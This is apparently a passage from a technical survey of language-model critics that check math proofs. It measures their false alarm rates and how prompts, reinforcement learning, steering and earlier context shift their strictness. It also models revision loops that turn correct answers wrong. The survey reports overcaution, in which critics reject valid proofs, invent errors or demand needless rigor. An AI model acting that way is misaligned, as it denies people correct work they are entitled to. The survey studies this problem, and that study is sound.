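| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 1.53 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 1.49 | 1.05 |

GPT-5.5's F1 is more than 20 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8's. Their d′ values are almost equal, which suggests that Opus separates valid from flawed proofs about as well but has a much higher threshold for objecting. Only GPT-5.2 separates them less well. The equal-variance model may not hold for these critics, and it is least reliable when two thresholds are this far apart, so I would not rank the four models whose d′ lies between 1.4 and 1.6.

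The benchmark's error analysis covers 95 valid proofs that GPT-5.5 rejected, and attributes 94 of the rejections to excessive strictness. The critic treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations and harmless notation as substantive errors. In the Ministral audit, by contrast, most false alarms were invented errors. However, the benchmark's categories were over-strictness, interpretation mismatch and "other", with none for invented errors. Every critic was also instructed to accept a claim only if the proof adequately justified it, which may have contributed to the rejections. But Opus had the same instruction and accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs.

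A critic can also raise a false alarm inside a flawed proof. To catch these, *AdvancedMathBench* has a second model, gpt-oss-120b, compare each critique with the experts' notes. It counts a claimed error as a "false positive" if the claim meets any of three conditions:

- It concerns a step that the experts did not mark as wrong.
- Its reason does not match the experts' reason in substance.
- The text of the proof does not support it.

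For whole proofs, the benchmark uses the term in the opposite sense. The rule makes an exception for claims about steps after the first fatal error. The experts did not have to annotate those steps, so a claim about them does not count against the critic just because it is missing from the experts' notes, but it can if the proof does not support it.

A critique scores 1 if it finds every relevant error and adds no material false positive, 0.75 if it finds the first fatal error but misses smaller ones or adds a few minor false positives, 0.5 if it rejects a flawed proof for mostly the wrong reasons, and 0 if its verdict is wrong. One example in the benchmark is a proof that, among curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. Its fatal error is in step 9, which treats a stationary curve as the minimum without showing that a minimum exists. Step 5 has a recoverable slip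 in the sign convention for a normal vector. A critic that rejects the proof only because of the sign slip gets half credit under this scoring but full credit under plain accept-or-reject scoring. On average, accuracy on flawed proofs drops by 12.3 points under the stricter scoring, and GPT-5.5's drops from 73.3 to 55.1. Some of that loss comes from false alarms and some from errors that the critic missed, and the scores do not separate the two.

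In competition grading, an unfounded objection lowers the solver's score. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA olympiad. The errors were meant to lower the score by a chosen number of points, and two annotators graded the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. Given the reference solution and the marking scheme, most models in the main comparison were too generous. In single attempts with one standard prompt, Kimi-K2.5 gave 2.24 points too many on average, Qwen3.5-27B 1.73 and Gemini 3 Pro 1.35, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.69 too few.

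Taking away the reference material can make a grader too harsh instead of too generous. On similar model-generated solutions, Qwen3.5-27B with its reasoning switched off gave 1.54 points too many with the reference and marking scheme, and 3.40 too few without them. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B also became less generous, but it still gave 0.63 points too many. Ma and colleagues saw a milder shift toward lower grades when o3 graded good proofs. The solutions that the Qwen models graded contain planted errors, so a low grade may come from an invented error or from an exaggerated penalty for a real one, and the results don't give a false alarm rate for error-free work.

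### From one step to a whole solution

If a critic flags each correct step with probability f, independently of the others, the probability that it flags at least one step of an error-free solution with n steps is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a critic wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, and its false alarms are independent across steps, it will flag at least one step in 33% of error-free 20-step solutions. If it wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, that share rises to 64%. To keep the share down to 10%, the critic could flag only about 0.5% of correct steps.

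The independence assumption is an approximation. A critic that flags 2% of steps could flag as few as 2% of 20-step solutions, if it always flags every step of a solution or none, or as many as 40%, if it never flags two steps in the same solution. Hard2Verify allows a rough check because it reports both per-step and per-solution rates, and its solutions average 9.3 steps. Under independence, GPT-5's rate of 5.7% per step would give about 42% per solution, but the observed rate is 14%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 11.9% per step would give about 69%, but the observed rate is 19%.

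This gap could have several causes. The critic is instructed to mark every step that rests on an error, so one mistaken objection leads to a run of flagged steps. A misread problem statement can do the same. The rate per step also includes correct steps in flawed solutions, where a critic may place a real error one step too early. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged about 27 of the 1,080 correct steps but only one of the 42 error-free solutions, so most of those steps must have been in flawed solutions. Error-free solutions may also be shorter than average, as they are in *PROCESSBENCH*.

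Longer solutions don't fully explain why false alarms become more common on harder problems. GPT-4o flagged 8.8% of the error-free GSM8K solutions, which average 5.1 steps. If flags on different steps are independent, that is about 1.8% per step. At the same rate, it would flag about 15% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions, which average 8.7 steps. It flagged 41.6%, or about 6% per step. Label errors may account for part of the difference. The first three experts agreed on 95.9% of the error-free GSM8K solutions but only 85.0% of those from OlympiadBench, so more of the OlympiadBench flags may be justified.

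### From rates to the reliability of an alarm

Alarm precision also depends on how much of the work is flawed. If the share π of solutions is flawed, it is

πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

For the middle setting in the earlier table of strict and lenient critics (H = 80%, F = 20%), this gives a precision of 80% when half of the solutions are flawed and 31% when a tenth are. With a tenth flawed, a critic that reads 1,000 solutions raises 80 correct alarms and 180 false ones.

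Flawed solutions make up a much larger share of benchmarks than of the work a critic would see from a strong solver. About 65% of the solutions in *PROCESSBENCH* and 79% of those in Hard2Verify are flawed. On Hard2Verify, 148 of the 154 solutions that GPT-5 flagged through its step verdicts were flawed, a precision of 96%. If only a tenth of the solutions were flawed, and GPT-5 flagged flawed and error-free solutions each as often as it did on Hard2Verify, its precision would be 42%. A critic's alarms therefore become less reliable as the solver improves, even if the critic stays the same.

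When most proofs are correct, a lenient critic's flags are more often right. At the rates reported in *AdvancedMathBench*, if a tenth of the proofs were flawed, precision would be about 28% for GPT-5.5 and 54% for Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus would miss more than six in ten of the flawed proofs.

### Beyond the labeled problems

*PROCESSBENCH* and Hard2Verify compare step indices or yes-or-no verdicts with the labels and ignore the written critique. A critic therefore gets credit for naming the right step even if its reason is imaginary, and an invented arithmetic mistake counts the same as a demand for one more line of proof. *AdvancedMathBench* compares critiques with expert notes, and this method agreed with human assessments of the critiques in 96.7% of cases. But if a critic finds a real error that the experts missed, the method counts it as a false positive.

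Experts can only label solutions they are able to check. Hard2Verify solutions took an average of 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review, and some took up to four hours. Research problems can take much longer and may have no reference solution.

A critic's false alarm rate on easier problems may not hold on harder ones, because critics change in different ways as problems get harder. On 91 proofs from doctoral qualifying exams, GPT-5.5's false alarm rate was 46.7%, more than twice its rate on the whole benchmark, while Opus 4.8's stayed at about 3.5%. Across the eleven models tested on this subset, models that were better at writing proofs tended to reject more of the flawed proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78) and accept fewer of the valid ones (−0.49). With so few models, the second correlation is weak evidence. If it holds, some of the models that developers would most want as critics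 of hard mathematics are also among the most likely to reject a valid proof.

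## What makes a critic stricter or more lenient

GPT-5.5 rejected 21% of the valid proofs in *AdvancedMathBench* and Claude Opus 4.8 rejected under 4%, but the two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to explain the gap. More informative experiments keep the solutions fixed and change one thing about the critic: its instructions, its training, how much work it judges at once, or the text it reads before the verdict. Most of these changes shifted the criterion (how readily the critic objects) much more than discriminability (how well it separates correct steps from errors), so critics that caught more errors usually also raised more false alarms.

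### One judge under three prompts

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, had the open-weight model Qwen3-30B judge the same solutions under three prompts:

- Under a general prompt, adapted from *PROCESSBENCH*, the critic checks the steps in order and stops at the first error. The prompt leaves open how much justification a step needs.
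- Under a prompt from the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of model-written proofs with human verdicts, the critic has a standard to apply. It should forgive slips that would cost one point out of seven, but fail a proof that skips long computations, calls a difficult step trivial or cites an obscure theorem.
- Under a strict olympiad prompt, from a pipeline that solves olympiad problems with Gemini, the critic may accept a solution "only if every step is rigorously justified". It must report every issue, including gaps in steps whose conclusions may be true.

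Each verdict was the majority of five runs. The first test used 19 competition problems with whole-number answers. For each problem, the researchers collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Precision here is the share of accepted solutions that have the right answer, and recall is the share of right-answer solutions that the critic accepts. The general prompt gave 74.9% recall at 58.2% precision, while the strict prompt gave 15.5% recall at 64.9% precision.

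Because the set is balanced, these two figures also determine how many wrong-answer solutions the critic accepted. With recall R and precision P, the share is

R(1 − P)/P

For the strict prompt, this is 0.155 × 0.351/0.649, or 8.4%, so the critic rejected about 92% of the wrong-answer solutions.

The second test used 429 of the proofs that experts had graded for Ma and colleagues, counting a proof as valid if it scored at least 6 out of 7. Another model's published precision, recall and accuracy on these proofs imply that about 22% of them are valid. The table gives the rejection rates calculated from that share by the same method as before, along with d′ and c from the equal-variance formulas.

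| Qwen3-30B as judge | Right-answer / wrong-answer solutions rejected | d′, c | Valid / flawed proofs rejected | d′, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General prompt | 25% / 46% | 0.58, 0.38 | 13% / 52% | 1.14, 0.53 |
| Corpus prompt | 33% / 56% | 0.60, 0.15 | 9% / 60% | 1.61, 0.54 |
| Strict olympiad prompt | 84% / 92% | 0.36, −1.20 | 44% / 95% | 1.79, −0.75 |
| Corpus prompt, after reinforcement learning | 83% / 90% | 0.32, −1.11 | 34% / 93% | 1.92, −0.54 |

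On the final-answer problems, replacing the general prompt with the strict one lowered the criterion by about 1.6 without improving discriminability (d′), which was low under every prompt. The fall in d′ from 0.58 to 0.36 may not reflect a real difference, because there were only 19 problems and the two criteria were so far apart.

The 84% is not a false alarm rate, because a right answer can rest on a guess or a flawed argument, and the strict prompt tells the critic to reject such solutions. Suppose that 52 of every 100 solutions with right answers are flawed, the share that Zheng and colleagues found for Omni-MATH. Even if the critic rejected all 52, its other 32 rejections would be among the 48 sound solutions, a false alarm rate of about two-thirds. The solvers here were stronger than those that Zheng and colleagues tested, so the flawed share is probably smaller and the false alarm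 rate higher. Under the same 52% assumption, the general prompt's false alarm rate could be anywhere from zero to about 52%.

The expert-graded proofs give a more direct measure. Under the strict prompt, the critic rejected 44% of the valid ones. Some of these may have lost a point for a slip, and a critic following the strict prompt exactly would have to object to it.

Switching from the general prompt to the corpus prompt made the critic reject fewer valid proofs (9% instead of 13%) and more flawed ones (60% instead of 52%). A change of criterion alone would have moved both rates in the same direction. The corpus prompt includes an explanation of which omissions matter, and this may have helped the critic apply a standard closer to the graders'. On the final-answer problems, where no grader's standard decides the label, the same switch did not change d′.

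Stronger models also became stricter under the olympiad prompt. GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47% of the right-answer solutions and 33% of the valid proofs under the general prompt, but 98% and 74% under the olympiad prompt. A developer might choose the olympiad prompt to get a careful critic, but with this model it would reject most valid proofs.

### Reinforcement learning and step-by-step judging

Mahdavi and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B on about 3,000 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the model when its verdict matched the human label. Training made the choice of prompt matter less. Before training, the model accepted 67% of the right-answer solutions under the corpus prompt and 16% under the strict one. After a separate training run with each prompt, it accepted 17% under the corpus prompt and 23% under the strict one.

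On the expert-graded proofs, training under the corpus prompt raised d′ from 1.61 to 1.92 but moved the criterion by more than one unit. On the final-answer problems, precision rose only from 60.4% to 62.6%, a gain smaller than the variation between repeated runs, while recall collapsed. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to notice missing justifications and to calibrate its verdicts without getting better at checking the mathematics, which fits the criterion shift.

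In a further experiment, the researchers put the correct final answer into the prompt, so the judge only had to compare two numbers to spot a wrong result. The untrained model still rejected 23% of the solutions with correct answers. A model trained with the answer in the prompt rejected 50%, and one trained without it but given it at test time rejected 79%. Almost none of the solutions that the trained models accepted had a wrong answer. The judges presumably rejected solutions with correct answers because of their reasoning, but it is unknown whether that reasoning was flawed, because the labels cover only the final answers.

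The researchers also had GPT-OSS-120B split each proof into steps and then judge each step separately with the whole proof in view. A proof passed only if every step did. On the expert-graded proofs, precision rose from 73.6% to 89.4%, but recall fell from 78.5% to 36.4% and overall accuracy from 89.1% to 85.1%. The critic accepted about 1% of the flawed proofs instead of 8%, but rejected 64% of the valid ones instead of 21%. The criterion fell from −0.31 to about −1.30, and d′ fell from 2.20 to about 1.9.

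This happens because false alarms accumulate over steps. If a proof has ten steps and the critic's errors are independent, a false alarm rate of just under 10% per step would cause 64% of valid proofs to be rejected. A rule that tolerated one or two doubtful steps would reject fewer, but the researchers left other ways of combining the verdicts to future work.

### Prompts that name an error type

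Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied explanations of moral judgments about images. The subject is far from mathematics, but the study is useful here because the researchers planted the errors themselves. They started from clean chains of reasoning, which annotators had checked, and made three kinds of flawed version. An omission deletes a step that the conclusion needs, a contradiction reverses an earlier claim, and a hallucination adds a detail that is not in the image or the text.

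A model then judged the chains under three prompts. The first, a generic prompt, asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The second defined the three error types and asked which, if any, was present. The third also told the judge to check for a missing premise.

| Judge prompt | Clean chains flagged | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Hallucinations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
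| Generic | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| With definitions | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Aimed at omissions | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Adding the definitions raised detection of omissions from 31% to 79% with no extra false alarms. Under the equal-variance formulas, d′ for omissions rose from about 0.35 to 1.65. Telling the judge to look for missing premises raised detection by another 11 points, but it also raised false alarms on clean chains by 30 points. The criterion fell from about 0 to −0.64, and d′ fell to about 1.28. With this prompt, the judge also did worse on contradictions and hallucinations, which Park and colleagues take as a sign that it applied the category in the prompt too broadly.

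Asking the judge to look for a missing premise comes close to inviting needless demands for rigor, because almost any everyday argument leaves some premise unstated. But the researchers did not sort the false alarms by what the judge objected to. They also don't name the judge model or give the number of chains for this comparison, so the percentages may be less exact than they look. In practice, a developer can aim a prompt at missing premises only after suspecting that premises are missing.

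Asking a critic for more output can also make it stricter. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* tested five models on more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The models gave a verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict with an explanation and a corrected program. They rejected more of the correct programs when they also had to explain and repair. But the prompts differed in both the task and the form of the answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models became stricter because they were asked to repair the code or because they had to write a longer answer.

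### Changing the critic from the inside

A developer can also change strictness without changing the prompt. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied verifiers that write one paragraph about each step of a solution, and suspected that a verifier already leans toward accepting or rejecting a step before it writes the paragraph. In the mistaken verdicts of Qwen3-8B that they read, the text mostly justified a conclusion. The model repeated faulty calculations without redoing them when it missed errors, and treated matters of style as mistakes in reasoning when it raised false alarms.

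To test this, they looked at the verifier's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. They had the verifier check each of 500 flawed solutions 16 times and kept the solutions on which it sometimes found the error and sometimes accepted everything. They recorded the hidden state at the paragraph break just before the verifier discussed the flawed step. They then subtracted the average state before a false acceptance from the average state before a correct rejection. Adding the resulting direction to the hidden state at every paragraph break while the verifier writes makes it reject more. A second direction, computed from correct solutions, makes it more lenient.

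In one case, the unaltered verifier rejected a correct step about a 4-by-5-yard rectangle, judging it unclear from the diagram which side was which. With the lenient direction added, it read the labels off the diagram and accepted the step.

This is some evidence that critics sometimes reach a verdict first and then generate a reason to support it, which the audit of Ministral's false alarms could only suggest. The paragraph the verifier writes may still affect its verdict, since steering changes both.

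When Zhou and colleagues steered the verifier in the same direction on every solution, they got the familiar trade-off. A stricter verifier located more errors but accepted fewer correct solutions. They did better by choosing the direction for each solution. A small classifier reads the hidden states, estimates whether the solution is fully correct, and steers the verifier toward leniency or strictness accordingly. On *PROCESSBENCH*, Qwen3-1.7B's F1 was 3.7 points higher with this method than with sampling several critiques and combining their verdicts, and the method used a quarter of the computation. The improvement comes from information about the solution that the verifier had not used in its verdict, which a uniform shift in strictness cannot supply.

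### Accounts of how the work was done

A critic often receives more than the work itself, such as the author's account of how carefully it was checked. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether such accounts, which they call procedural traces, make a reviewing model accept work too readily. They built 19 tasks from restaurant reviews. In each, a customer lists several requirements, and an assistant recommends either a restaurant that meets them all or one that fails exactly one. The reviewing model accepts or rejects the recommendation. When the restaurant fails a requirement, the text given to the model always includes the review that shows it.

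Within each task, the recommendation and the reviews stayed the same, and only the presentation varied. There were four levels of trace:

- no trace
- a short summary in four steps
- a detailed walk through each requirement
- the detailed version with an added claim to have double-checked one requirement, which is false when the recommendation is wrong

The reviews appeared either with or without a label naming the restaurant they described. Five models judged every combination three times, giving 4,551 usable judgments.

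Over all conditions, the models rejected 99.3% of the bad recommendations with no trace and 100% with the most elaborate one, and 98% of these rejections named the requirement that the restaurant failed. But longer traces made some models reject more good recommendations. With unlabeled reviews, the false alarm rate over all five models rose from 39% without a trace to 60% with a detailed one. Adding the false claim of a double check did not raise the rate further.

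Chen and colleagues conclude that the criterion moved and discriminability did not, since c fell from −0.94 to −1.59 while d′ was 2.42 without a trace and 2.66 with a detailed one. The evidence that discriminability stayed the same is weaker than it seems. When a model catches every error, its hit rate gives little information about how much better it could have done, and d′ depends on a correction for perfect scores. The models missed about four of the 285 bad recommendations without a trace and none with a detailed trace. If they had caught those four, d′ without a trace would have been about 3.2, and the detailed trace would appear to have lowered it. The rise in false alarms doesn't depend on these four cases.

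The same four cases also affect the tradeoff between missed errors and false alarms. The researchers calculate that, with equal numbers of good and bad recommendations, the detailed trace is worthwhile only if a missed error is about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

The effect appeared mainly in three open-weight models. With unlabeled reviews, moving from the lowest to the highest trace level raised the false alarm rate from 58% to 96% for qwen3-next-80b, from 53% to 75% for minimax-m2.5 and from 37% to 58% for gemma-3-27b. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 started much lower and rose by 8 and 11 points, but neither rise was statistically significant. Both Claude models come from one developer and differ from the other three in many ways, so the study cannot show which difference made them steadier.

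Labeling the reviews reduced false alarms in every model. At the most elaborate trace, the rate for qwen3-next-80b fell from 96% to 65%. The models' stated reasons explain much of this drop. Two models, one of the five reviewers and one outside model, sorted the 934 reasons for false alarms, and human annotators checked a sample. In about 60% of the false alarms without labels, the reviewer complained that it could not tell which restaurant a review was about. This complaint disappeared with labels. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the reviewer objected that no review positively confirmed a requirement, a needless demand for rigor in another setting. Most of the others cited evidence against the restaurant that did not rule it out.

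Even with labels, the three open-weight models raised more false alarms as the trace grew. The researchers attribute this to the claims of checking rather than to length, because the longest trace did not always produce the most rejections. But the longest trace has only one more step than the detailed one. A better test would have used filler text of the same length with no claims of checking.

### Earlier audits in the same conversation

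Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested whether a critic's own previous work affects its next verdict. Before judging a solution, the critic saw a finished exchange about a different problem, in which it had audited a solution and then, on request, corrected it. In the control condition, the earlier exchange was filler of the same length, in which the model had only restated a problem in its own words. The request that followed the exchange was exactly the same in every condition.

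They tested Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Ministral-3-14B on 465 error-free solutions from *PROCESSBENCH*, with eight verdicts on each solution. Compared with the filler, the earlier audit and repair lowered the false alarm rate by 4.0, 3.6 and 8.8 percentage points respectively. They repeated the test with five wordings of the request, and the rate fell in all 15 combinations of model and wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 points. The filler itself slightly raised Qwen3.6-27B's rate and had little effect on the other two models.

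To separate a better ability to tell flawed solutions from correct ones (d′) from a shift in the threshold for objecting (the criterion), the researchers ran the same conditions on 929 flawed solutions. With the main wording, the hit rate fell only slightly, from 90.8% to 90.5% for Qwen3.6-27B, from 90.1% to 88.5% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and from 96.9% to 95.7% for Ministral. Compared with having no earlier exchange, the criterion moved toward leniency in all 15 combinations, and the shift remained significant in 13 after correction for multiple tests, while d′ did not change significantly in any.

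Discriminability may still have improved slightly, since the estimated changes in d′ were positive in 13 of the 15 combinations. A change in d′ is harder to detect than a change in the criterion. The criterion is based on half the sum of the z-transformed hit and false-alarm rates, while d′ is their full difference, so the uncertainty about d′ is twice as large and a change in it must be twice as large to be significant.

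When Ministral became more lenient, it mostly dropped the kinds of complaints that were unfounded. Arithmetic and algebraic objections accounted for 97% of the reduction, and the hand audit had found no defensible objections of either kind. The "logical" complaints hardly became rarer.

What the earlier audit had found also mattered. In Ministral, an earlier audit of a flawed solution, followed by a real correction, lowered the false alarm rate by about 5.6 points more than an earlier audit of an error-free solution did, and this held for all five wordings. If the model simply carried the tone of one verdict over to the next, reporting an error should have made it harsher instead. For the Qwen models, the difference was mostly too small to establish, partly because Qwen3.6-27B often insisted that the flawed solution was correct and so had no error to repair.

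Announcing a future task had less consistent effects. Telling a model that it, rather than another model, would repair the solution changed its false alarm rate by less than half a point. But telling Qwen3.6-27B that it would have to repair the solution only if it reported an error, rather than in any case, raised its false alarm rate by about 3 points, the opposite of what would happen if it were trying to avoid work.

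Reasoning alone makes the two Qwen models raise far fewer false alarms. With reasoning on, the earlier audit lowered their false-alarm rates by 1.3 and 1.1 points relative to the filler, or roughly a fifth, about the same proportion as before. The criterion again moved and d′ did not, but this time the critics' overall accuracy on correct and flawed solutions did not improve, because few false alarms were left for the greater leniency to remove.

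The researchers kept only models whose false alarm rates changed in a preliminary test of explicit framing, such as a sentence urging strictness or leniency, which may limit how far the finding extends. The effects of these sentences varied by model. The lenient one had a strong effect on Ministral but lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's rate by under 2 points, while the strict one raised it by 12. Two Gemma models responded to neither sentence, so the researchers excluded them from the main analysis but still ran the audit-and-repair experiment on both. Gemma-4-26B showed no clear change, and Gemma-4-31B's false alarm rate was about 1.6 points higher after the earlier audit than after the filler.

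## Revision loops that turn correct answers into wrong ones

When a critic in a revision loop raises a false alarm about a correct solution, the rewrite can either leave the answer correct or make it wrong, which is called a *harmful flip*. The loop is still worth running if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong, and that depends on the solver as much as on the critic.

### One round of revision

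Suppose a solver gets a share p of its answers right. A critic flags a share f of the correct answers and a share h of the wrong ones. The reviser spoils a flagged correct answer with probability b and repairs a flagged wrong one with probability r. If unflagged answers stay as they are, accuracy after one round is

p′ = p − p·f·b + (1 − p)·h·r

Take a critic with h = 0.8 and f = 0.2, and a reviser with r = 0.3 and b = 0.4. A solver that starts at 90% loses 7.2 points to harmful flips and gains 2.4 from repairs, so it ends at 85.2%. A solver that starts at 50% loses 4 points, gains 12 and ends at 58%. The losses and gains balance when accuracy is

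p* = hr / (hr + fb) = 0.24 / 0.32 = 75%

Above 75%, this loop does more harm than good. Equivalently, a round raises accuracy only if alarm precision, the share of alarms that point to real errors, exceeds b/(b + r), which is 57% here. Precision falls as the solver improves, so a loop that helps a weaker solver can hurt a stronger one, even with the same critic and reviser.

Running the loop longer lowers a good solver's accuracy further. If the four rates stay the same and the rounds are independent, each round closes 32% of the gap between the solver's accuracy and the break-even point, whether the solver starts above or below it. The 90% solver falls to 85.2%, then 81.9%, then 79.7%.

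The critic's strictness also changes the break-even point. The table uses the hit and false alarm rates of the critic from the signal-detection example. Discriminability, b and r are the same in every row.

| Critic setting | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Break-even accuracy | 50% solver after one round | 90% solver after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 52% | 5% | 89% | 56.8% | 89.8% |
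| Middle | 80% | 20% | 75% | 58.0% | 85.2% |
| Strict | 95% | 48% | 60% | 54.7% | 75.6% |

The weak solver does about equally well with any of the three critics. The strong solver loses 14 points with the strict critic and almost nothing with the lenient one, so the better the solver's work, the stronger the reason to use a lenient critic.

The model applies the same rates to every problem, although critics tend to flag more correct work on harder problems, where solvers also start with fewer correct answers. It treats all false alarms alike, though some are probably more harmful than others. A reviser can satisfy a needless demand for rigor by adding a line, but a false claim that 31 − 24 is 8 may lead it to change the answer. The model also leaves out changes to unflagged solutions, which can happen because many loops ask for a new answer whatever the critic said. It assumes that rounds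 are independent, but a critic that has objected to a correct step once is likely to do so again. Because it counts only final answers, it does not capture the harm when a revision replaces a sound argument with an unsound one that reaches the same result.

### Self-correction without an answer key

In 2023 several groups reported that language models improved when they reviewed and rewrote their own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023; not the *Pessimistic Verification* team) reran some of these experiments in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. The models they tested are long out of date, but the paper clearly shows how an evaluation can hide revisions that turn correct answers into wrong ones.

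The model answered a question, reviewed its own answer, and then answered again using the review. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the review prompt for two of the three tasks came from an earlier paper and read "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer," which presupposes that there are problems. In the default prompt, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 were told that the answer might be correct or incorrect and asked to report any serious problems. Each model went through at most two rounds.

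The tasks were GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (five-option multiple-choice questions) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts, here answered from memory). GPT-3.5 answered the full sets of 1,319, 1,221 and 100 questions, respectively. The other models answered samples of 200 questions each from GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, and 100 from HotpotQA.

The last column comes from the earlier papers' way of running the loop, in which the experimenters check each answer against the correct one and stop revising as soon as it is right.

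| Model and task | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | With stopping on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
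| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | not run |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% | not run |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not run |
| Llama-2-70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% | not run |

If revision stops as soon as an answer is correct, no correct answer can be changed to a wrong one. In the one-round model, this sets f to zero, so accuracy cannot fall. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy rises even if the model learns nothing from its review. GPT-3.5 recovered 13.9 of the 24.2 percentage points it had missed on CommonSenseQA, or 57%, while guessing at random among the untried options would recover 50% in two rounds. The gains disappeared when the models had to decide for themselves whether to keep an answer.

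The published accuracies also put bounds on how many right answers became wrong. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time and its accuracy fell by 1.2 points, so at most about 13% of all its answers can have gone from right to wrong. On CommonSenseQA, accuracy fell by 37.7 points in the first round, so the model must have changed at least about half of its right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options there often look relevant to the question, and that asking the model to find problems pushes it toward one of them.

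In two of their examples, GPT-3.5 changes a correct answer to a wrong one. In the first, Terry eats 2 yogurts a day, and 4 yogurts cost 5 dollars. The model correctly calculated that he spends 75 dollars in 30 days. In its review, it also correctly calculated that 4 yogurts last two days, which comes to 2.50 dollars a day. But it then multiplied this daily cost by the 15 two-day periods in the month and changed the answer to 37.50 dollars. In the second, the model correctly answered that a thrust with a sharp sword would cause a puncture wound. Its review included the objection that fencers normally use blunted swords, although the question specified a sharp one, and the model changed its answer to "competition."

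A false criticism can also lead to a repair, which the one-round model doesn't allow for. In one problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, counting them twice. When reviewing its answer, GPT-3.5 blamed the statement that she needs 0.75 bags per guest, which was given in the problem. It then recalculated from scratch and got the right answer.

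Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the review prompt on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and none raised accuracy on either task. For GPT-4-Turbo, the final losses on GSM8K were only one to three questions in 200, too few to distinguish from chance. Llama-2's losses were much larger and depended on the wording. After one round on GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 62% to 58% with a prompt to verify its answer and explain, and to 43.5% with a prompt to report serious problems.

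Huang and colleagues also found other reasons for inflated gains. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 debating one another's answers reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. In a writing task that required the model to use 20 to 30 given words, an earlier paper's first prompt had not clearly told the model to use all of them. When they added that instruction to the first prompt, the model's first drafts used 81.8% of the words, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

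### Exact checkers and trained revisers

In these experiments the critic and the solver are the same model, and nobody checked each criticism. Criticisms can be checked on puzzles that have an exact checker. In graph coloring, for instance, the solver must color the points of a network so that no two connected points match, and a short program can list every violation. If the critic reports a clash between two points that have different colors or no connection, it has invented the clash. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on graph coloring, planning problems and the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. The model's accuracy collapsed when it criticized its own solutions and rose substantially when a sound external checker criticized them. Most of the gain remained when the checker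 only told the model to try again, which suggests that the gain came mainly from the reliable verdict rather than the explanation of the error.

Developers can also train a model to revise better. In SCoRe, Kumar and colleagues (2024) did this with multi-turn reinforcement learning, teaching a model to correct its own answers without outside feedback. In the one-round model, such training could raise second-attempt accuracy by making the language model spoil fewer right answers or repair more wrong ones. Higher accuracy alone doesn't show which happened, so a report on a trained reviser needs both flip rates.

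*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs no training. A model writes eight solutions to a problem, then puts each through four rounds of continuing or rewriting it, criticizing it and correcting it. A majority vote over the eight final answers decides the result. The paper tracks how often corrections turn wrong answers right and right answers wrong, and reports that individual corrections are noisy. For some models and rounds, corrections spoiled more answers than they repaired. Accuracy could still improve, because spoiling a correct answer in one of the eight solutions rarely changes the vote.

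Most of the reported gain does not depend on the critic. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on a set of MATH problems, a plain vote over eight solutions reached 29.4%, the full procedure reached 58.0%, and a version in which the corrector received no critique reached 55.6%. The comparison with the plain vote also favors revision, because the full procedure generates text 104 times per problem and the vote only 8 times. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the two with equal computation.

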